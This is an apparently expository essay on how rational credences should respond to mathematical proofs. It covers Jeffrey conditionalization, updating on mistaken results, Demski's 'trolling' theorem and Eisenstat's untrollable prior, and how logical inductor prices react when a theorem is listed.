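Jeffrey conditionalization lets evidence shift a credence without taking it all the way to 1. The agent takes a list of propositions A₁, …, Aₙ, exactly one of which is true. Her experience gives her new credences in these, and she works out her credence in any other proposition H by

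new Cr(H) = new Cr(A₁) × old Cr(H | A₁) + … + new Cr(Aₙ) × old Cr(H | Aₙ).

If one item on the list gets credence 1, the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

Return to the agent with the independent prior who already knows E, and let X be "H entails E". Her credence in X is 0.56. Her credence in H is 0.571 given X and 0.182 given not-X, which makes 0.4 overall. She now finds a long proof of X and trusts it at 0.95. Her new credence in H is

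0.95 × 0.571 + 0.05 × 0.182 ≈ 0.552.

If a referee finds a gap in the proof and her credence in X falls back to 0.56, the same formula returns her credence in H to 0.4. If someone then shows that H does not entail E, her credence in H falls to 0.182. She can make these changes because she did not give X or its negation credence 1 before the matter was settled.

She has to get the 0.95 from outside the formula, perhaps from how often proofs of that length and kind pass checking. The choice of list also matters, because the formula holds fixed her credences conditional on each item.

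### Finding out why a proof failed

In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Weisberg argues that Jeffrey conditionalization fits badly with the idea that what we learn from an experience depends on our background assumptions. For example, neither Jeffrey conditionalization nor ordinary conditionalization seems able to handle undercutting defeat, in which new information discredits the grounds for a belief without directly counting against the belief. Weisberg's argument concerns perception, but mistaken proofs raise the same difficulty.

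Suppose the student checks her formula with a long truth table. Before she starts, she has credence 0.5 that the formula is a tautology (T) and credence 0.1 that she will miscopy it, and she treats the two as independent. If she copies it correctly, every row will come out true exactly when T is true. If she miscopies it, she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that every row will come out true, whether or not T is true. She completes the truth table, and every row comes out true. The table below compares two ways she could respond.

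| | Before | Jeffrey conditionalization on T and not-T | Conditionalization on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, copied correctly | 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
| T, miscopied | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Not-T, copied correctly | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Not-T, miscopied | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Credence in T | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Credence in T if she later finds that she miscopied | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Her credence in T rises to 0.95 whether she uses Jeffrey conditionalization on T and not-T or conditionalizes on "every row of my table came out true". If she then finds that she checked the wrong formula, her credence should drop back to 0.5. It does if she conditionalized on the table result, but Jeffrey conditionalization leaves it at 0.95 because it keeps T independent of whether she copied the formula correctly.

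Listing all four combinations would avoid this only if she could supply the new credences herself. Gallow attributes the problem to evidence whose bearing depends on the agent's theories, and proposes a new rule for such evidence, with conditionalization as a special case. Ordinary conditionalization is enough for the student if she treats her own table as she would a tutor's report. She learns for certain only how the table came out, and uses her views about her own reliability to decide what this implies about T.

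### When what is learned is false

People sometimes become certain of a mistaken result. The usual arguments for conditionalization do not show how they should then adjust their other credences, because those arguments assume that whatever the agent learns is true, which philosophers call factivity. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, drop this assumption for agents who learn logical as well as empirical claims.

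They begin with a bookmaker. An agent has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E", where X is now any proposition. Her credence in X given E is therefore 0.5, but she plans to adopt 0.4 if she becomes certain of E. The bookmaker arranges three bets:

- She pays 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if X and E are both true.
- She pays 8 cents for a ticket worth 40 cents if E is false.
- If she becomes certain of E, she sells him, for 40 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if X is true.

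If she becomes certain of E and E is true, she loses 8 cents whether or not X is true. If she becomes certain of E but it is false, she loses 68 cents if X is true and gains 32 cents if X is false, so the bookmaker no longer has a sure profit. Michael Rescorla fixed this by calling off the third bet if E is false. She then loses 8 cents in every case.

Pettigrew's original argument for superconditionalization has a similar gap. The rule requires one weighting over the personally possible worlds to fit both an agent's old credences and her planned ones. For each discovery, the argument counts her losses and inaccuracy only in the worlds that remain open afterwards, a restriction Staffel and De Bona call pseudo-factivity. The argument shows that an agent who breaks the rule is irrational by her own standards once she has become certain, but not how she fares if she has ruled out the actual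 world. Staffel and De Bona think this should matter to the agent herself because, like an author who expects her book to contain some error, she knows she will sometimes become certain of falsehoods. She may therefore wonder whether always conditionalizing is wise.

To close the gap they adapt a method from Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*. It rests on a reflection principle, which turns Huttegger's averaging condition into a requirement: an agent's present credences must be a weighted average of the sets of credences she might have later, with the same weights for every proposition. Let Cr₁, …, Crₙ be the credences she would adopt on becoming certain of E₁, …, Eₙ, no two of which can both be true, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the weights. Conditionalization follows in three steps:

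1. Crⱼ gives Eⱼ credence 1 and the other sets give it 0, so averaging yields Cr(Eⱼ) = λⱼ.
2. For the same reason, Cr(X & Eⱼ) = λⱼ × Crⱼ(X).
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives Crⱼ(X) = Cr(X | Eⱼ), provided Cr(Eⱼ) is above 0.

No step uses the assumption that she becomes certain of Eⱼ only if it is true, and the argument for the principle does not need it either. The earlier agent planned to raise her credence in C from 1/2 to 3/4 whatever she discovered. The bookmaker made her the same second offer in every case, so his 23 cents did not depend on whether her discovery was genuine.

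Pettigrew's proof requires a credence in every world, which agents who learn by direct elimination may lack. Staffel and De Bona therefore say that an agent prefers one option to another if it has the higher expected value on every weighting of worlds that fits her credences. They prove that she breaks the reflection principle exactly when a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit in every combination of personally possible world and discovery. They also prove that she breaks it exactly when some alternative set of present and future credences is more accurate in every such combination. If her planned credences are also compatible with being certain of the corresponding discoveries, the principle implies superconditionalization. They need this further condition because someone who planned never to change her credences would satisfy the reflection principle.

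Pettigrew has some doubts about the principle. It doesn't worry him that someone who has taken a hallucinogen can expect to become confident that she can fly, because those later credences are irrational. He is less sure about a person whose evidence permits two sets of credences, and who holds one in the evening while knowing that she will wake up with the other. The principle rules out this combination, and he has no firm view about whether it should.

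### Five ways to read the result

Staffel and De Bona test their result on the case of Bob, who wants to hang a swing from a tree. He calculates whether the tree can bear the load, makes an error he could easily have avoided, and becomes certain that the swing is safe. Superconditionalization requires him to update on this mistaken conclusion. Staffel and De Bona consider five responses to the case.

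| Response | Verdict on Bob's update | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Embrace the result completely | Rational from his point of view | He is never told to correct his arithmetic before relying on it |
| Embrace it and add norms for inputs | Rational only if he calculated carefully enough by some further standard | The added norms do much of the work |
| Embrace it as a description | None, since the model only describes his reasoning | It may predict nothing |
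| Return to logical possibilities | Irrational, because he is certain of a mathematical falsehood | The model cannot represent logical learning |
| Require that what is learned be true | A violation, excusable only if he did all he could | It needs added norms as well |

To support the first response, they imagine that Bob hires a tree expert who, through a mix-up, names the wrong species. Few people would blame Bob for acting on that advice, and a defender of this response says the same about his arithmetic.

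The second response requires further norms, but Bayesians already need norms of this kind, because the standard theory has no rule against becoming certain of an empirical truth by a lucky guess. The response leaves open how strict the norms should be, so they might permit a subtle mathematical error but not a crude one.

The third response appeals to those who accept Dogramaci's charge that norms based on personal possibilities never require anything. Staffel and De Bona think the charge is weaker for changes in credence over time. Take his example of someone with credence 1/2 in rain, 1/2 in snow and 3/4 in "rain or snow". If she learns that it is snowing, superconditionalization requires her credence in "rain or snow" to be at least 1/2. If it drops to 1/4 instead, we could defend her only by going back and attributing a bizarre set of possibilities to her. They add that a model flexible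 enough to fit any behaviour would also be useless as a description. If a model does make definite predictions, we can read them as norms.

Those who return to logical possibilities hold that the Bayesian framework represents what an agent's evidence supports, whether or not she has worked it out. One objection is that Goldbach's conjecture, or its negation, would then have full support from evidence that nobody knows how to use. Defenders of the truth requirement believe that only knowledge counts as evidence. They still need a separate norm against becoming certain of falsehoods, which brings them close to the second response.

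Staffel and De Bona reject the third and fifth responses and leave readers to choose among the others. For mistaken proofs, adding norms for inputs seems best. Mathematicians judge a careless slip more harshly than a gap that escaped several referees, though a person who completely trusts the argument will update the same way in either case.

### Taking a theorem back

The theorem about false learning shows how an agent who has become certain of a mistaken result should adjust her other credences, but not how she can recover from the mistake. The worlds she discarded still count when we assess her bets, but she gives them zero credence, and superconditionalization cannot raise it. Garber's rule cannot raise it either once she has given "H entails E" credence 1.

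An agent who repaired her ur-prior can undo the repair. In the worked example, she restores 0.2 to "H is true and E is false" and updates again on the known evidence E, and her credence in H returns from 0.571 to 0.4. To do this, she must remember the ur-prior and everything she has learned since. She must also find and undo any later repairs that relied on the mistaken proof.

Dogramaci's rules permit retraction because every permission to adopt a credence, including certainty, can be defeated. He remarks that a sufficiently trustworthy guru could defeat even one's justification for believing a tautology. But his rules do not specify the new credence, and he lets people keep beliefs after forgetting their reasons for them. If someone believes a claim on Smith's word, forgets where she heard it, and later learns that Smith is a liar, he holds that her belief remains justified. Learning that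 a proof has failed may therefore leave many beliefs based on it unchanged. Dogramaci also takes seriously Christensen's worry that ordinary self-doubt constantly defeats certainty, and grants that perhaps only high credences survive it. If so, R1 would seldom apply to a long proof.

The student who conditionalized on how her truth table came out is best placed to recover from a mistaken proof, because she kept a record of what she had actually observed and some credence that she had made a mistake. But she has to think in advance about how her reasoning might fail, and she stays short of certainty even when her proof is sound, so a bookmaker who knows the truth could exploit her.

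## Order and drift over a long series of proofs

An agent who sees only correct proofs can still go badly wrong if she conditionalizes on each theorem in turn. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in a conjecture H and in each of E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, and treats all of these statements as independent. A colleague then proves to her that if H is true, so is E₁, then that if H is true, so is E₂, and so on.

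She takes each result as a bare conditional, and learning one can never raise her credence in H. Half of her credence in H lies in the case where E₁ is false. The first proof removes that half and takes nothing from her credence in not-H, so her odds on H halve, and they halve again with each later proof.

| Consequences of H shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on H | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:4 | 1:8 | 1:2ⁿ |
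| Credence in H | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1/(2ⁿ + 1) |

After ten proofs her credence in H is below one in a thousand. Proving consequences of not-H raises her credence in H. Three such proofs would take her from 1/9 back to 1/2, and three more would take her to 8/9.

If the colleague then proved E₁, E₂ and E₃, the agent's credence in H would return from 1/9 to 1/2, because the conditionals add nothing once she knows their consequents are true. He can therefore use the conditionals to move her credence only while he withholds those proofs.

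### The trolling theorem

The researcher Abram Demski, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, shows that this weakness is very general. In the simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the agent's credences meet three conditions:

- A computer program can calculate them.
- They are coherent as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, has credence 0.

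Take any sentence H in which she has a credence strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove to her can then push that credence as close to 0 or to 1 as he likes. Demski calls this person a troll, though he never tells her anything false. The proof has three steps:

1. Some theorem T has Cr(T | H) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise a program could calculate Cr(S | H) for any sentence S and answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" if it isn't. It would answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Logicians have proved that no program can do this and also halt on every sentence.
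2. Since T is a theorem, so is "if H then T". When the agent conditionalizes on it, she keeps only her credence in "H and T", which is at most half of her credence in H, and all of her credence in not-H. Her odds on H therefore fall by at least half.
3. Her new credences still meet the three conditions, so the troll can repeat the trick. To raise her credence in H, he applies it to not-H.

The conditional in step 2 may be true for reasons unrelated to H. T is a theorem, so any sentence implies it, and the troll could just as well have proved "if not-H then T". The agent treats the conditional in step 2 as evidence against H only because she doubts T. A logically omniscient agent would have no such doubts, but no program can calculate such an agent's credences.

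Demski proves a similar theorem for an agent who conditionalizes on "it is provable that if H then T", rather than on the bare conditional, and is certain that whatever is provable is true, much as Garber's condition (K\*) requires. So the problem isn't confined to the bare conditional, even though the agent in the example of the two computer programs learned an entailment without losing confidence in H. Here the troll lowers the agent's credence that H is irrefutable. If H is refutable, it provably implies everything, including T. If H is irrefutable, it provably implies T only if T is irrefutable too, and the troll chooses a T for which the agent thinks this has at most an even chance. Learning of the proof therefore cuts her odds that H is irrefutable by at least half, and her credence in H can't exceed her credence that H is irrefutable.

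This argument depends on H being a mathematical statement. If H is instead about which program somebody chose, an agent with Garber's independent prior can learn any number of entailments without changing her credence in H.

A troll can make the agent almost certain of a false conjecture shortly before someone refutes it. For some sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the troll can also make her credence swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, though this may not matter much because nobody can settle those sentences.

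### Trolls without skill or malice

The troll in this proof has to search for theorems that the agent doubts. In a follow-up from May 2016, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski shows that the troll could instead go through every theorem of arithmetic in turn, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and prove that an undecidable H implies each one. The agent's odds on H shrink to 0, though not necessarily by half each time, as long as her credence that the first n theorems all hold, given H, shrinks to 0 as n grows.

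It has to shrink to 0. Otherwise a program that picked truth values at random, in line with the agent's credences, would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent theory that contained all of arithmetic, and no program can do that. So knowing the troll's exact procedure doesn't help the agent, and neither does having much more computing power than he has, unless she uses that power to prove the theorems before he does.

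Demski worries less about hostile colleagues than about the order in which an agent's own search finds proofs. A mathematician who spends years deriving consequences of a conjecture, but never of its negation, may be trolling herself, skewing her own credence in the conjecture by her choice of what to prove.

One response is to stop treating proofs as something to conditionalize on. Demski had wanted a rule on which an agent's earlier self would endorse her later credences. In June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (GLS is the logic of provability used in the main theorem), he distinguished two kinds of endorsement. An agent might require her later credences to match her earlier conditional ones, which amounts to conditionalization. Or she might only be disposed to defer to her later self, so that

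Cr(X | my later credence in X will be p) = p.

The second requirement, a form of the reflection principle, implies the first if the agent knows exactly how she will react to each proof. But working out her reactions may take more computation than she can do in advance, and in that case she can trust her later self without conditionalizing.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way to keep conditionalization by changing what the agent conditionalizes on. Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, from January 2018. The agent imagines that nature shows her an endless sequence of sentences, produced as follows:

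1. Every sentence S has a fixed weight μ(S) above 0, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Nature draws sentences at random according to these weights, one after another.
3. If a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", nature throws it back and draws again.

The agent's credence in S is the probability that S appears somewhere in the sequence. If S is the fifth theorem she sees, she conditionalizes on "the fifth sentence is S", which is stronger than S.

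As long as the sentences so far have settled neither S nor not-S, either could come next. The probability that S comes next is at least μ(S), and likewise for not-S, so

μ(S) ≤ Cr(S) ≤ 1 − μ(not-S).

No choice of theorems can push her credence outside these limits until S is settled.

To compare her with the agent at the start of this section, suppose H, E₁, E₂, E₃ and their negations share almost all the weight equally, with a tiny remainder for everything else. Both agents then start with nearly the same credences.

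| Consequences of H shown | Credence in H, conditionalizing on each conditional | Credence in H, conditionalizing on its place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.234 |

The 0.375 comes from averaging over which of H, not-H, E₁ and not-E₁ nature will draw first after showing her "if H then E₁". Each has probability 1/4. If nature draws H, H is true. If it draws not-H or not-E₁, H is false. If it draws E₁, H still has an even chance of being true. Her credence in H is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. It can never fall below the weight of H, which is just under 1/8, whereas the other agent's credence falls below that at the third proof.

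Her credences also converge. For any sentence S, there is a large but finite set of sentences such that nature will almost certainly draw S or not-S before drawing anything outside the set. Only finitely many logical relations hold among the set's members, so after some point she has seen all of those she will ever see. Later theorems then hardly affect her credence in S. The limit depends only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order. If she eventually sees every theorem of arithmetic, the limit is a coherent set of credences that respects all of them.

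However, a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, points out that the bound usefully protects only finitely many sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than a thousand sentences can have a weight above 0.001. For all the others, the bound allows credences below 0.001. Many of the unprotected sentences will be much like the protected ones, so the choice of which to protect is rather arbitrary.

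The prior also includes no logic beyond "and", "or" and "not", and it must assign probability 1 to every tautology in those terms, however long. Eells objected to the same requirement on Garber's agents. Appel tried to relax both features in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). Appel's agent keeps a pool of programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences, discards those that reject what she has seen, and so gradually learns which constraints the theorems obey. But a constraint that has held so far may later rule out both S and not-S. Since one of them has to come next, the agent comes to expect that some sound constraints will eventually stop holding. Appel had not solved this problem.

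### Allowing for how someone chose the theorem

Eisenstat's agent never updates its beliefs about how nature selects theorems. After a hundred consequences of H and none of not-H, it still expects nature to draw the next sentence using the original weights, whereas a person would begin to suspect a pattern.

With ordinary evidence, an agent should clearly take into account how it was selected. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a salesman who must tell the truth but need not tell all of it. He mentions that a box has a blue stamp, and blue stamps are more common on boxes that contain diamonds than on empty ones. The buyer learns both that the box has the stamp and that the salesman chose to mention it, when he would have kept quiet about any sign that the box was empty. Someone made the same point to Demski about theorems, comparing them with balls that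 another person picks out of a ball pit. How much one can learn from the balls about the rest of the pit depends on how that person picks them.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are ten statements, E₁ to E₁₀, and the agent again gives each credence 1/2, independently of the others and of H. She ends up seeing proofs of three conditionals of the form "if H then E". If her colleague picked those three in advance and all of them turned out to hold, her credence in H should fall to 1/9. But suppose he went through all ten looking for three that hold, and picked at random among those he found. He was bound to succeed if H is false, since all ten conditionals are then true. If H is true, he needed at least three of the ten statements to be true, which has probability 968/1024. Her credence in H should then fall only to

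968 / (968 + 1024) ≈ 0.486.

So she should condition on how her colleague chose the theorems, if she can. She may be unable to, because his choice can depend on theorems she hasn't proved. To work out why he showed her this one, she might have to know everything else he would have shown her. Demski had found no good general way to model a troll's strategy. The agent is better placed when the proofs are her own, because she knows whether she tested consequences she had picked beforehand or kept looking until she found some. Eisenstat's result is encouraging because it shows that even a crude and mistaken theory of selection is enough to make her credences converge.

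### When the order of proofs matters

*Learning with Confidence* (2025) notes that conditionalizing on A and then on B gives the same credences as conditionalizing on B and then on A, namely Cr(X | A & B), provided that A and B don't contradict each other. So with a finite list of theorems, a troll who chooses the order can change an agent's credences along the way but not her final ones. If the agent at the start of this section sees three consequences of H and three of not-H, she finishes at 1/2 whatever the order. If the two kinds alternate, starting with a consequence of H, her credence moves between 1/2 and 1/3. If the consequences of H all come first, it drops to 1/9 and then recovers. An endless list has no last theorem, so the order can determine whether her credence converges.

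The same holds for Pettigrew's agent. The order in which she rules out worlds doesn't affect which worlds remain, but her final credences are guaranteed to be the same in every order only if she uses one weighting throughout. If her credences fit several weightings, superconditionalization lets her plan with one of them for the first proof and another for the second.

Jeffrey conditionalization can depend on order even with a single proposition. If one referee's report moves an agent's credence in a theorem to 0.95 and another's moves it to 0.3, she ends with whichever figure came last. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) uses conflicting evidence like this to show that the rule does not commute. Describing each report by its Bayes factor solves the problem because, as Schwarz observes, Bayes factors do commute. If the agent starts at 0.5, the two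 reports have factors of 19 and 3/7, and together they take her to 0.89 in either order.

Repairs to an ur-prior can interfere with one another. Suppose an agent gives credence 1/8 to each of the eight combinations of H, E and F, and repairs her ur-prior by transferring credence, as in the worked example. If she proves first that H entails E and then that E entails F, she ends with credence 7/8 in F. If she proves them in the opposite order, her second repair moves 1/8 from "H, not-E, not-F" to "H, E, not-F", a combination her first proof had already ruled out. Her credence in F is then 6/8 until she notices the error and repeats the first repair.

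Under rules for piecemeal reasoning, the difference can be permanent. By Dogramaci's norm for entailments, a student who finds that A implies B, but has less credence in B than in A, should raise her credence in B or lower her credence in A. Suppose she always does this by setting both credences to their midpoint, and she proves that A implies B and that A implies C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
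| At the start | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After proving that A implies B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After then proving that A implies C | **0.4** | **0.6** | **0.4** |
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After proving that A implies C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| After then proving that A implies B | **0.45** | **0.45** | **0.5** |

Both final sets of credences satisfy the norm for both entailments, so it gives her no reason to change either of them.

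Designers of early expert systems met the same problem with ordinary evidence. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program, used "certainty factors". Under their original definition, favourable evidence removes some fraction of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis, and unfavourable evidence removes some fraction of the credence in it. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) gives an example in which the credence starts at 0.4. If evidence that removes 70% of the doubt comes first, the credence rises to 0.82, and evidence that halves the credence then lowers it to 0.41. In the reverse order, the credence falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

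Dogramaci could say that the student may rationally end up in either position, since his norm leaves the choice of adjustment to her. But she has read the same two proofs in both cases, and the order in which she read them is not evidence about A. She could avoid the difference by adjusting her original credences to both proofs at once, but she would then have to remember those credences, which Dogramaci does not require of a rational thinker.

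## How a logical inductor's prices respond to a proof

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices for sentences. One program recalculates all the prices together every day, while another adds theorems to a list. By contrast, a student who sets conflicting credences to their midpoint changes only two opinions at a time. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and that the price of every sentence eventually settles, whatever order the theorems arrive in.

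*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces the subject through programs that search for a proof of a statement within a fixed resource limit. Such a program either finds a proof or doesn't, while a logical inductor also gives intermediate values to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

### A market in sentences

The market has four parts:

- A deductive process is a program that produces a list of sentences and adds to it day by day. One example lists, on day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Another would be a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.
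- Prices run from 0 to 1. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.
- A trader is a program that works out a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, depending on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A remaining world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on the list true.

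The remaining worlds determine what a trader's holdings could be worth. For each day and each world that remains on that day, we add the trader's cash to the value its shares would have in that world. The trader exploits the prices if these totals never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them.

Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Before the sentence is on the list, it is false in some remaining worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 50 cents for each day of trading. Once it is on the list, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining world. The trader has risked only a limited sum and now gains 50 cents a day forever, so these prices fail the criterion.

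A trader can also profit from sentences that never join the list. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, and "A or B" then joins the list. At least one of A and B is true in every remaining world, so the shares, which cost $5 in total, are worth at least $10.

According to the usual betting argument for coherence, an agent is irrational if it would lose money to a bookmaker who knows more logical facts. The logical induction criterion is weaker, because an agent violates it only by losing an unlimited amount to a bookmaker whose bets can be computed efficiently.

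Garrabrant and colleagues also require the number of shares a trader buys to change continuously with prices. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents". They would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it would be false. If they switch continuously, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

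### How the algorithm sets a day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader. The k-th trader on this list enters the market on day k.
2. It runs a version of each trader with each whole-dollar budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on. If the original trader's losses had reached that budget on an earlier day, in some world that remained on that day, this version stops trading for good. Otherwise the algorithm shrinks the day's trade, if necessary, so that this version cannot lose more than its budget in any remaining world.
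3. It adds all these trades together into one combined trade. The k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b).
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trade would gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world, including worlds that break the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

Suitable prices always exist. If we raise the price of every sentence the combined trade would buy and lower the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1, the adjustment is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trade buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries different sets of fractions as prices until it finds one that is close enough.

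The combined trade therefore gains less than a dollar in total. If an efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trade's gains would also grow without limit, so no such trader exists.

The list of theorems affects the calculation only at step 2, through the traders' budgets. No step sets the price of a listed sentence to 1. Traders do not receive the list, so they must run the deductive process or do the mathematics themselves. A sentence that no trader's strategy mentions gets price 0, so on an early day a theorem and its negation may both have price 0.

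### One sentence before and after its proof

An invented market with two traders shows how a listing takes effect. Let S be the true sentence that a particular distant digit of π is 7. At price p, the first trader, a statistician, buys 0.10 − p shares in S each day, so it sells when p is above 0.10. The second, a calculator, works out the digit and buys 1 − p shares each day from day 3. Each has a single budget of $1, and their trades have equal weight.

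| Day | Price if S joins the list on day 5 | Price if S stays off the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.10 |

On day 3 the price moves to 0.55, where the calculator's purchases match the statistician's sales. The calculator now buys 0.45 shares a day. On each day's trade, it loses about 25 cents in worlds where S is false, and the statistician loses about 20 cents in worlds where S is true.

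The price does not change on day 5, when S joins the list, because both traders can still afford their trades. But the worlds where S is false no longer count, so the calculator's money is no longer at risk. By day 7 the statistician has only 19 cents left and has to trade less, and on day 8 it is out of the market. If S had stayed off the list, the calculator would have run short of money on day 7 despite having the right answer, and the price would have fallen back to 0.10.

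The full algorithm also runs versions of the statistician with budgets of $2, $3 and so on, halving the weight for each extra dollar. After the listing, the price would therefore rise in steps, through about 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90, as one version after another ran out of money.

So a sentence S need not get price 1 on the day it joins the list, but its price must approach 1. If the price settled at 0.98, a trader could wait until S was on the list and then buy a share every day, gaining 2 cents on each without risk.

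The algorithm gives no special status to proof, unlike Dogramaci's rule R1 for becoming certain of what one has proved. In the example, the largest price rise before day 8 came from the calculator's arithmetic, two days before the listing.

### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

On any particular day, we know only that the prices lie between 0 and 1 and that the combined trade gains very little. The more impressive results concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit:

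- The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting prices are coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, and if A provably implies B, the limit for B is at least as high as the limit for A.
- The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute lies strictly between 0 and 1.

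Another result, provability induction, concerns a series of theorems. Suppose an efficient program writes down a theorem φₙ for each day n. The price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs get longer so fast that φₙ is proved only long after day n. For example, suppose a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Each instance, "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2", can be proved by running the program. The inductor eventually gives each new instance a price near 1 before anyone has time to run the program on that input.

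Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy could believe a new one before proving it. If the price of φₙ on day n kept falling below 0.95, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and use the payout to buy the next one.

This theorem describes good prediction rather than a response to proof, and it gives no useful bound on how long the learning takes. It also doesn't apply to a single sentence, so an inductor may price Goldbach's conjecture badly until someone proves it, and for some time afterwards.

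### Is the new price the old conditional price?

Garrabrant and colleagues do not test their prices against Garber's, Pettigrew's or Dogramaci's rules. Except for results credited to Garrabrant and colleagues, the comparisons below are inferences from their definitions and theorems.

One of those results is that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. For example, we could set every price to 0 on day 23 and return to the original prices on day 24. The criterion therefore implies no rule about the change from any particular day to the next. At most, it could imply that the changes obey some rule from some unspecified day onwards.

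The two-trader market violates conditionalization on the day of the listing, because the price of S given S is 1 but the price of S stays at 0.55. Conditional prices may not even make sense on an early day. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 while B costs 1 cent. The ordinary formula would make the price of A given B 12, so they cap conditional prices at 1.

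Even so, *Logical Induction* proves that conditioning works in one sense. If we take an inductor's prices conditional on B every day, the resulting sequence is a logical inductor for the original axioms together with B. The same holds if we condition on a growing list, using B₁ on the first day, "B₁ and B₂" on the second, and so on. We can therefore turn an inductor for pure logic into one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on the axioms.

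This theorem shows that the conditional prices are good prices for someone who has added B to her axioms, but not that the original inductor's prices change to them when B is added to its list of theorems. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the daily prices of an inductor for pure logic, and suppose that on day n we use Pₙ conditional on the first n theorems. The next day we condition on one more theorem, but we also replace Pₙ with Pₙ₊₁. Conditionalization accounts for the added theorem but not for the change in the underlying prices.

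That second change protects the inductor from trolls. The trolling theorem applies to any algorithm whose prices, from some day on, always obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", never give a theorem price 0, and change only by conditionalization on the listed theorems. Somebody could order the theorems so that such an algorithm's price for some undecidable sentence swung forever. But a logical inductor's prices converge for every deductive process, including one that lists theorems in that order, so no algorithm of this kind produces a logical inductor for every list.

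Demski's simpler troll relied on the fact that no program can compute coherent credences that give a positive credence to all the theorems of arithmetic together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor for pure logic gives all these theorems together a positive probability in the limit. This is possible because the inductor's daily prices only approach the limiting prices, which no program calculates exactly.

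In the long run, a new theorem may give a logical inductor almost no new information. Suppose an efficient program can write down, on day n, the theorem that will join the list on day n + 1. By provability induction, the theorem's price on day n approaches 1 as n grows. A more general result in the paper, which covers linear relations between truth values, implies that the price of "X and the new theorem" approaches the price of X, for any X that an efficient program picks each day. The price of X given the new theorem therefore approaches the price X already had, so any large change in the price of X must have a cause other than conditionalization, such as a trader's calculations.

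This argument does not apply to every list. If the list contains all theorems with proofs of at most n characters, finding the new theorems may take much more time than an efficient program has. A theorem could then be on the list for a long time before any trader noticed it.

### Remaining worlds and personally possible worlds

The inductor's remaining worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. Both sets shrink as theorems come in and can include worlds where a mathematical truth is false.

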